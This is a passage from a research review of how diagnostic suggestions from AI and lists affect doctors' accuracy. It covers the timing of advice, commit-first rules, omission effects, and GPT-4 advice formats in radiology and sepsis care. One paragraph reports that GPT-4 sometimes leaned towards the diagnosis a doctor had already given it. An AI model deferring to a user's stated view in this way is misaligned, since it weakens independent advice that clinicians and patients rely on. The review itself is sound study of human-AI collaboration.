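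That figure is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. It erred in 120 readings, and pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. They had also been wrong without AI in 81 of those 93, and the other 12 were the harmful switches. In the remaining 27 readings, pathologists did not accept the model's answer. Even if they had been right without AI in all 27, the model could have turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in at most 39 readings (12 + 27). It did so in 12, so the rate of harmful adoption was at least 31%.

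The 81 shared failures limit how much a human check can protect against the model's errors. In at least two-thirds of the readings the model got wrong, the pathologist had also been wrong without it, so a pathologist who ignored the model would not have caught the error.

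## Suggestions before or after the expert's own judgment

A wrong suggestion might do less harm if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing it, but a correct one might also help less. In an AI-first workflow, the doctor sees the AI's answer before recording their own, and in an AI-second workflow, they see it afterward.

Common reasoning errors can justify either order. Anchoring is a reason for doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, because a doctor who reads "cellulitis" before examining a painful leg may never move far enough from that diagnosis. Premature closure supports showing the suggestions first, since a doctor who has already settled on cellulitis may dismiss a late suggestion of thrombosis. By then the doctor has also chosen which questions to ask, and may not have asked about surgery. Both effects could be real, in which case the better order depends on which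 is larger and how often the AI is right.

### Early and late lists in general practice

The best-known evidence for early suggestions is a British trial from 2015, in which 297 general practitioners (GPs) each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in every case a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, for example, had a clot in the lungs that could easily be mistaken for a chest infection. The GPs read a short description of each patient and then asked any questions they liked, and a researcher on the phone put the answers on their screens.

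A control group worked without help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The late group gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw a list of the diseases that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. The GPs were right in 63% of cases without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The early list's advantage over no help was statistically significant (odds ratio 1.31, 95% interval 1.03 to 1.66), but the late list's was not (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.37). The researchers found no sign that the early list helped only in hard cases, or that it made GPs ask more questions or take longer.

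The early list achieved its gain of 6 points in a design that favoured it. The list contained 17 diagnoses on average, and the right one was always among them. It stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the GPs had to confirm that they had read it. The researchers also put the diagnoses in random order so that GPs would not ignore rare diseases at the bottom.

The trial also provides weaker evidence that early lists beat late ones than that early lists beat no list. The researchers compared each list with no help, and accuracy differed by only 4 points between the early and late groups. The intervals for accuracy overlap, at 66% to 73% for the early group and 62% to 70% for the late group.

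A replication makes it less likely that the early list's benefit was due to chance. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) translated the materials into Greek and repeated the experiment with 150 family physicians. The odds ratio for the early list was 1.67 (interval 1.21 to 2.31), and combining the two trials gave 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67). In both countries, physicians who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis.

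In 2017 the British researchers reported a more realistic test, in which 34 GPs saw actors playing patients in a mock consulting room. On one day the GPs saw six patients using their ordinary records software. On a later day they saw six others using a program that listed possible diagnoses as soon as they typed in the reason for the visit. Their accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58%, and they did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer. Because the GPs always used the program on the second day, practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement from one patient to the next within each day, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial practice effect. The study also did not test showing the list later in the consultation, so it supports early suggestions without showing that their timing mattered.

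### Why an early list might help

An early list could help by making doctors doubt their first guess, so that they look for more evidence and change their minds more readily. Three online experiments with British family doctors, published in 2022, tested this idea and found little support for it.

In one experiment, 194 doctors diagnosed two cases each, one with a list and one without. After they read further, ambiguous information, their certainty in their initial diagnosis fell by 0.99 points on a 10-point scale with the list and 0.72 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They changed their diagnosis about equally often (50% of the time with the list and 47% without it). In another experiment, 248 doctors could choose to see up to seven more facts about each patient. There was no clear difference in how many they asked for, with an average of 4.4 with a list and 4.2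 without one. Doctors with a list rated these facts as more supportive of their initial diagnosis, although the researchers had written the facts to favour no particular diagnosis and had expected doctors with a list to judge them more sceptically.

The researchers suspected that the doctors looked for their own guess on the list and felt reassured when they found it. For the last experiment, they recruited new doctors and gave them a list without the diagnosis that most people guessed. The odds that a doctor would change diagnosis were about twice as high with this list as with the complete one (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.14 to 4.03), but no higher than with no list. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares doctors from two separate experiments and most of the other measures showed no significant difference. Reassurance would also help explain why the Berlin students grew more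 confident when they consulted a printed list.

These experiments differed from the earlier trials in ways that limit how well they can explain those trials' results. All the doctors had to write down a diagnosis and rate their certainty before they saw the list, whereas the GPs in the 2015 trial saw it before recording anything. So the experiments tested a suggestion that came early in the case but after the doctor had committed to an answer. The researchers acknowledge that stating a diagnosis may have made the doctors less willing to change it. The doctors could also investigate much less, requesting at most seven further facts, compared with an average of 19 questions per case in the earlier trials.

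An early list may also change which questions doctors ask rather than how many. The notes from the consultations with actors provide some evidence for this. Without the program, GPs mostly recorded findings related to their final diagnosis, while with it they also recorded findings relevant to other diseases. But the program required GPs to enter symptoms as they went along, and they entered about 12 items per consultation, compared with fewer than two without it. The notes may therefore show a change in what GPs wrote down more than in what they asked.

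### A trial that favoured late suggestions

People do sometimes change their plans in response to late suggestions. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, doctors and students wrote their own plan for each case and then consulted an early version of Isabel, the program that later failed to improve outcomes in the Swiss emergency departments. They added at least one important diagnosis in 12.5% of 751 case episodes, but they also deleted important tests from their plans in 44 episodes.

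*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) compared the two timings among 190 Canadian students, residents and practising physicians. Participants worked through 16 written cases. They began each one by listing possible diagnoses from the patient's age, sex and main complaint, such as a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing. The early group then used Isabel, the diagnosis support tool, revised the list, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised the list first, then used Isabel and revised again.

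Participants added an average of 2.3 diagnoses after using Isabel early and 0.9 after using it late. But the late group's final lists included the right diagnosis more often, 30% of the time compared with 25% for the early group (a difference of 5 points, interval 1 to 8).

The trial had no group that worked entirely without Isabel, but the late group's lists from just before they used it can serve as a rough control, because they had by then read the whole case without its help.

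| Right diagnosis on the list after reading the whole case | Before using Isabel (late group) | Isabel used early | Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Everyone | 21% | 25% | 30% |

In this comparison, students got nearly all of the benefit of early use. Practising physicians did no better with Isabel's early suggestions than without them, perhaps because they could already think of most diseases that a single complaint suggests. This difference is only suggestive, because each group had just 30 to 37 people and the researchers did not test this comparison. It also conflicts with the British trial, in which the benefit did not depend on experience.

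The late group may have had an unfair advantage. They got an extra chance to revise after reading the whole case, and Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that looking again might itself have helped. The late group also spent 189 seconds per case with Isabel, compared with 89 for the early group. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, predicted that early use would bring the greatest improvements. The published paper's hypothesis was instead that early use would add diagnoses and late use would improve accuracy, which is much closer to what happened.

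### A language model as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if doctors see a language model's suggestions before or after making their own judgment. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner and recruited 70 American doctors, 39 of them residents. They used the same vignettes and one-hour limit as the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had made little difference.

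In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the system and read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept their answers. The system also compared the doctor's answers with its own, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw this comparison automatically, while the AI-first group could ask for it. Doctors in both groups could then question the AI.

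Doctors scored 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources. Both AI groups did significantly better than the doctors using ordinary resources, but the 3-point difference between the AI groups was not statistically significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6). GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

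The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the most practical part of the answer. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on this part than the AI-second group (interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which made up most of the total score.

However, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps did change after doctors read the AI's second opinion, rising in 52 cases (36%) and falling in 12 (8%). Doctors had already earned full marks in 61 of the 146 cases, so only 85 or so could improve, and about 60% of those did. Scores changed far more than in the British and Greek trials, where the late list was only a set of names. Doctors may find it harder to ignore an AI that criticises their diagnosis and explains its own, particularly when they must either revise or confirm their answer.

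The trial's design makes the difference between the orders uncertain. The researchers randomised sessions of up to five doctors instead of individuals, which left the groups unequal in size and in where the doctors worked. Doctors from one Boston hospital made up 56% of the AI-first group but 35% of the AI-second group. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points between the orders, but would probably not have detected a difference of 3. The 8.9-point advantage comes from only part of the score, and Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory.

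The comparison with ordinary resources has a different weakness, because it had no separate control group. The 75% baseline is the AI-second group's own score before they saw the AI's analysis. Their 7-point improvement therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. They also knew the AI's answer was coming, so they may have put less effort into their own first answers. The AI-first group's 10-point improvement is relative to different doctors, some from different hospitals.

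The order may also have changed the advice, because the AI sometimes leaned towards answers the doctor had already given it. The AI-second group may therefore have received a less useful opinion. If so, some of the AI-first group's advantage came from the AI answering independently, and would have appeared even if the doctors in both groups were equally open to advice.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing a language model's answer followed the model more closely than doctors who saw its answer from the start, which anchoring does not predict. The doctors worked on 82 difficult hormone-related cases with a model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case before seeing the model's answer, while three other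 junior specialists and three residents saw it along with the case. Accuracy was similar, with the first group ranking the right diagnosis first in 48% to 56% of cases and the second group in 45% to 62%. On a scale where 1 means that a doctor's results matched the model's perfectly, the first group's final answers scored 0.72 to 0.88 and the second group's 0.29 to 0.75.

Perhaps doctors who had already struggled with a hard case knew when they needed help. But the groups were tiny and not randomised, and one unusually independent specialist in either group could have changed the result. The study is therefore better evidence that committing to a judgment first does not guarantee independence than that it reduces independence.

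### Reading order in radiology

Radiologists faced the same choice before language models existed, because software that marks suspicious areas on a scan can show its marks immediately or only after the radiologist has read the scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls these the concurrent-reader and second-reader approaches, respectively. Most commercial products had evidence for one of these uses. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved products follow the second-reader approach.

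In an early experiment on when to show experts AI suggestions, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and decide whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

The results gave some support to both predictions. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time in the AI-first group and 65% in the AI-second group. The AI-second group rarely used the advice, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

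The flag alone also affected what radiologists reported, though less when they had committed to their own judgment first. The AI displayed a red flag whenever its confidence reached 60%, so findings at 58% and 62% looked almost equally likely, but only the latter had a flag. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the AI-second group. The order made almost no difference to how often radiologists reported flagged findings that needed urgent care (67% against 65%), perhaps because they examined those more carefully whatever the AI showed.

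Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for AI-second, but those figures say little. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. The results for findings on which experts usually agree are more informative:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |
| AI-second | 94% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's answer early gained the radiologists 2 points when it was right and cost them 4 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, AI-first is the more accurate order when

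2*p* > 4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed two-thirds. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, and at that rate AI-first would be ahead by 1.6 points. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the threshold is only illustrative. The reasoning behind it is more secure: if an early answer pulls experts towards the AI whether it is right or wrong, the better order depends on how often it is right.

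Later work shows that making their own judgment first does not stop experts from moving towards the AI's. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* assessed each sample on their own before seeing the AI's estimate, and then moved about halfway towards it on average. They moved whether or not this made their answer more accurate, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

Experts can still reject an AI's answer after seeing it first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as one from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at least partly because this AI raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

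Showing the AI's answer only after experts have given their own usually takes longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, cites two studies that compared the orders. Radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the AI's marks after reading the scan themselves, but reading took longer. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, the median time per ultrasound image was 6 seconds without AI, 7 seconds with the AI's answer alongside and 11 seconds when it appeared afterwards. The veterinary experiment found no such difference, but its participants' speeds varied so much that it could easily have missed one.

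Software makers do not fully control when experts see a suggestion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined records from 148 radiologists whose software warned them of possible clots in the lungs. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the warnings arrived after they had opened the scan, so software that could have helped them decide which scans to read first served mainly as a check on a reading already under way. The records do not show whether the radiologists had formed an opinion by the time the warning appeared.

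### Why the better order varies

One likely reason for the difference is how much evidence the expert still has to gather. The British and Greek physicians chose their own questions, so a disease on an early list could prompt one they would not otherwise have asked. In the Canadian trial, everyone eventually read the same complete case, whatever they had thought of at the start. Radiologists also see the whole X-ray at once. This would explain why early lists helped GPs more than they helped practising physicians in Canada, but the evidence is indirect because the lists did not change how many questions the GPs asked.

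Experts may also accept a late suggestion more easily when they don't have to give up their first answer. A doctor writing a differential diagnosis can add thrombosis and keep cellulitis. In the 2015 trial, GPs had to name the most likely disease, so accepting a late suggestion meant admitting that their first answer was wrong. Sibbald and colleagues suggest this is why their results differ from the British ones. The explanation also fits the imaging studies, since the pathologists could move part of the way towards an AI's estimate, while the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer and seldom did.

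The advice itself can get better or worse as the case goes on. Late users of Isabel could enter symptoms from the whole case, while early users had only the main complaint. GPT-4 had the full case in either order, but when it went second it also received the doctor's opinion, which could influence it. A late suggestion is therefore likely to be most useful when the software receives all the new evidence but none of the doctor's conclusions.

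The form of the suggestion probably matters too. A list of seventeen diagnoses in random order, unlike a red flag beside one finding, gives a doctor no single answer to anchor on. The success of showing lists early in general practice is therefore weak evidence for showing doctors an AI's single preferred answer before they examine the patient.

### Rules that make the expert commit first

A commit-first rule requires experts to record an answer before they can see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they take advice. Other designs show the AI's answer only on request, or make the user wait while it loads. Fogliato and colleagues review several experiments on such designs, mostly with members of the public. Green and Chen found in 2019 that asking people for a provisional prediction slightly improved their final predictions.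 Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people who were forced to think were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no effect on anchoring or accuracy from having people answer before they saw the AI's answer.

Whether such a rule makes experts more accurate depends on how much good advice it blocks along with the bad. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the AI could correct the doctor in 25.5 of 100 cases and mislead the doctor in 10.5. If a commit-first rule lowers helpful adoption by Δ*a* and harmful adoption by Δ*b*, it improves accuracy only when

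10.5 × Δ*b* > 25.5 × Δ*a*

The rule must therefore reduce harmful adoption at least 2.4 times as much as it reduces helpful adoption. That is hard to achieve with a doctor who already follows only 10% of the misleading answers. Even if the rule stopped that doctor from ever being misled, it would prevent a wrong diagnosis in only about one case in 100. If it also lowered the share of good corrections the doctor accepts from 40% to 35%, it would cause slightly more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

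The required ratio depends heavily on how much better the AI is than the expert. If the AI is right 70% of the time, like the doctor, the rule improves accuracy as soon as it blocks more bad advice than good. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it could correct the doctor in 28.5 cases and mislead the doctor in 3.5, so the rule has to reduce harmful adoption about eight times as much as helpful adoption. On accuracy alone, a commit-first rule suits an AI that is no better than the people using it, and becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a hospital might accept a few more missed corrections if the rule kept doctors from adopting the AI's most dangerous mistakes.

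The rule also creates a record of the expert's unaided judgment, which an AI-first workflow does not. Everett and colleagues could count the cases in which GPT-4 raised or lowered a doctor's score only in the AI-second group, because those doctors had recorded an answer beforehand. Nobody knows how often doctors in the AI-first group gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI. A hospital that always shows the AI's answer first would have the same difficulty finding out whether its doctors could do without it.

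Several designs might keep the benefits of both orders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer immediately but requiring radiologists who disagree with it on a critical finding to explain why in writing or get a second radiologist's opinion. When participants in their study reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group already wanted to consult a colleague more often (22% of the time, compared with 9% in the AI-second group). But a rule that applies only to disagreement makes agreeing with the AI the easiest option, so radiologists could accept more of its wrong answers.

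A doctor could instead ask the AI for a broad list of possible diagnoses before taking the patient's history, then record a diagnosis and compare it with the AI's at the end. The early list could prompt questions about surgery while there was still time to ask them, and the later comparison could use everything the doctor had learned. None of these experiments gave the same doctor suggestions at both points in a case.

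## Single answers, lists and explanations

A list of possible diagnoses can prompt a doctor to ask about recent surgery, but only if the list includes a blood clot. If it doesn't, the doctor has to remember that the list may be incomplete and think of the clot unaided. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. Their results bear on whether an AI model should give an expert one answer, several answers, or one answer with its reasoning.

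### How a list can hide what it omits

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to set out the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) reported that people barely noticed when branches were missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the main experiment. College students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each cause accounted for. The full tree had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw a pruned tree with three of the named causes. Everyone was told that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

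Students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed, when it should have gone to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition | 14% | not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | not shown |
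| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", judging by the full tree | 8% | 47% | 61% |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When the researchers removed those three branches, people attributed only 6 more in every 100 to "all other problems". A second study found the same pattern, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

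The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put 22% of failures under "all other problems", when they should have put 44% there, judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and his colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. With only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, though, the difference between mechanics and students could be due to chance. The mechanics also still assigned more than half of the missing share to the causes that remained on the tree.

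Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes. They might be unsure which category a cause belongs in, and count a loose cable as a battery problem when the tree's designer had put it under ignition. Or they might trust the designer to have included everything important. The experiment varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and had people generate causes and sort them into categories. Failure to think of the missing causes was widespread, and uncertainty about the categories made it worse. Trust in the designer explained none of the effect.

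If the same is true of AI suggestions, warning doctors that a list may be incomplete will do little good. The warning corrects misplaced trust, but the doctor still has to think of the missing disease. The students in Berlin had such a warning, and their confidence rose anyway. However, trust could matter more with AI than it did in the fault-tree experiment, because a fault tree on paper has no track record. A doctor who has seen a model give good answers for months may have more reason to assume that a disease it leaves out is unlikely.

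### When seeing some ideas makes others harder to recall

A list might also make it harder to think of what it omits. In the standard memory experiment, people study a list of words and then try to recall them. People who get a few of the words as reminders often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminders. Psychologists call this part-list cuing. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes the impairment as very robust after five decades of research.

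Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations for why reminders of some words on a list make the others harder to recall. The reminders may keep coming to mind and block the other words. People may silently recall the reminders first, which suppresses their memory of the rest. Or the reminders may disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the words. Each explanation fits only some of the experiments.

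Most of these experiments test people on words they learned a few minutes earlier, while a doctor draws on years of training. But researchers have also found the impairment when people recall general knowledge, and *Part-set cuing in option generation* (2009) found it in a task much closer to brainstorming. People came up with significantly fewer options when the researchers showed them some first.

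Reminders can also help. Lehmer and Bäuml describe experiments in which reminders improved recall after a 48-hour delay, or after people had imagined themselves in a different setting. People had probably lost touch with the situation in which they learned the words, and the reminders brought it back. A doctor who last read about a rare disease at medical school may be in a similar position, so memory research does not clearly predict what an AI's list would do.

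In the Berlin experiment, an incomplete list seemed to affect whether students chose the right disease more than whether they thought of it. This looks more like the fault-tree effect than a failure of recall, and suggests that incomplete lists impair recall only slightly, if at all, in diagnosis.

### What naming alternatives does to confidence

Naming more possibilities can make people less attached to their favourite, although the evidence so far makes lists seem to narrow people's thinking. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) with 59 junior doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right side of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis (a stomach infection), ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above".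 The other half were given a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

The long list named three diagnoses that the short list left under "none of the above". The doctors gave "none of the above" on the short list a probability of 50%, but they gave the same diseases a total of 69% on the long list, counting the three named diagnoses and "none of the above". The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Every doctor presumably knew about appendicitis, a classic cause of pain in that spot, but naming it still made a large difference.

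A similar effect made medical students more likely to recommend a brain scan. Redelmeier and his colleagues asked 148 students about a woman who had a fever and a headache and was taking steroids for lupus. One version of the case stated that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other version also named four more serious conditions, including infection and bleeding inside the skull. The share of students who recommended a scan was 20% with the short version and 32% with the long one. The researchers did not establish whether the extra scans would have been worthwhile.

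These results fit the fault-tree experiments better than they may seem to. In both cases, people judge the listed possibilities more likely and the unlisted ones less likely. The formula from support theory shows how a list can make a doctor less certain of a wrong diagnosis and still draw attention away from the right one. In the earlier example, the doctor gave cellulitis a strength of 6 and a vague "something else" a strength of 1, so cellulitis looked 86% likely. Suppose an AI model now suggests a ruptured cyst and gout, and the doctor gives them strengths of 2 and 1. Cellulitis falls to 6/10, or 60%. But the patient has a clot, which is still part of "something else", and that has fallen from 14% to 10%, so the doctor is less likely to look for the clot despite being less sure of cellulitis.

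How a list divides up the possibilities also affects how important each one seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that a branch of the fault tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An AI model that lists three kinds of skin infection separately but groups all blood vessel problems under one heading could therefore make an infection look more likely, even if each item is reasonable.

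### GPT-4's advice in three formats

In their radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues compared a list with two kinds of single answer. The 101 radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, based on a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's best diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

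| Format of GPT-4's advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists followed the first diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

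Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. It also beat the list by 9.7 points (interval 3.2 to 16.3). Length does not explain this, because the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189. The radiologists did not seem to notice the difference, since they rated all three formats about equally helpful.

The radiologists with the list did worst when GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong. They followed that diagnosis 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, and 63% of the time when the explanation was sound. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were both right, the three groups followed the diagnosis at nearly the same rate (88% to 91%).

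One case was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and more masses in her liver. The cause was a melanoma that began inside the eye. GPT-4 named melanoma in its step-by-step answer and mentioned it as a possibility in its single diagnosis. Its list of five diagnoses left melanoma out. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by a lymphoma, an inflammation that resembles a tumour, a sarcoma and sarcoidosis (a disease that causes clumps of inflamed tissue).

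Spitzer and colleagues suggest, citing the fault-tree research, that a list of five named diseases makes doctors less likely to consider others. This may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists favoured the first disease on the list. A doctor who believed the list was complete could still have chosen the second or third item, and in 3 of the 20 cases the right diagnosis was on the list but not first. Perhaps the radiologists trusted GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 also gave reasons why each of the other four diagnoses was less likely, which may have made the first look better by comparison.

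The percentages for wrong diagnoses come from very few cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the plain answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. A few unusually plausible mistakes among the seven could have produced much of the difference.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the researchers used a separate prompt for each format, which changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. Its first diagnosis was right 15 percentage points more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. The gap between the two groups of radiologists was smaller, at 9.7 points, so better advice could explain all of it. The list included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, so it was no less informative overall, but the radiologists would have had to look past the first item to benefit.

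Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the quality of the advice from its format. When they looked only at cases in which GPT-4's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. In these cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the plain answer and 78% without AI. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most. They also analyzed all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But that adjustment doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses being easier to spot than others. In another analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the list shrank to 3.9 points and could easily have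 been due to chance.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gives radiologists better help than asking it for a list, but much weaker evidence that showing the reasoning makes the same diagnosis more useful. To test that, researchers would have to get one set of diagnoses from the model and present it in each format.

### One recommendation or several in intensive care

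A second experiment did keep the underlying advice the same. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors use an AI system that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. For each patient, the system finds 100 similar cases in hospital records, groups them by treatment, and ranks the treatments by how many patients in each group died.

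The researchers first checked the system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, following the recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the treatment the original doctors had chosen. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and those are the cases where a doctor is most likely to want advice.

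The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans per case, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if a panel of five experts had given it the highest rating. Every physician did one case without AI. For the other cases, one group saw the system's top recommendation, another saw two or three options to consider, which always included the top recommendation, and a third saw one to three options to avoid.

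Many researchers would have expected the less prescriptive formats to work better, because they leave the doctor more room to think. They didn't.

| Help given | Physicians chose an optimal plan | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | no advice |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

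The only statistically significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12). No format differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came close. The researchers had planned to analyse the panel's full seven-point ratings instead of counting optimal choices. On that measure, the single recommendation had a smaller advantage over no AI (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.89 to 1.67), so the 9-point gain in the table may be partly luck.

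Physicians did surprisingly well with a recommendation that was optimal less than a third of the time, partly because they usually didn't follow it. They chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't see it. They were not clearly better at accepting good recommendations than poor ones.

The physicians did adapt poor recommendations well. The researchers had arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. Two plans were neighbours if they matched on one axis and were one step apart on the other. For example, if the system recommended stopping both fluids and vasopressors, a physician who thought this too risky might stop the fluids but keep one vasopressor running.

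When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they chose a neighbouring plan 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without AI. The neighbours of a poor recommendation were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. In one case, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluids didn't work. The system could not have recommended that plan, because conditional plans were not among its options.

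Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think it happens because a recommendation that conflicts with the physician's own plan makes them reassess the patient. Seven physicians described something like this, writing that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One felt as though someone was looking over their shoulder. By contrast, several of those who saw options to consider were confused when the options conflicted, and 23 physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

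Physicians could also have ended up next to the recommendation without thinking carefully about the case, simply by moving towards it and stopping short. In these cases, the plans next to the recommendation happened to be good ones. If the best plan had been on the opposite side of the grid, moving towards the recommendation would have taken physicians further from it. Physicians did react differently to good and poor recommendations, which suggests that they were using judgment. But the experiment had only six cases, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

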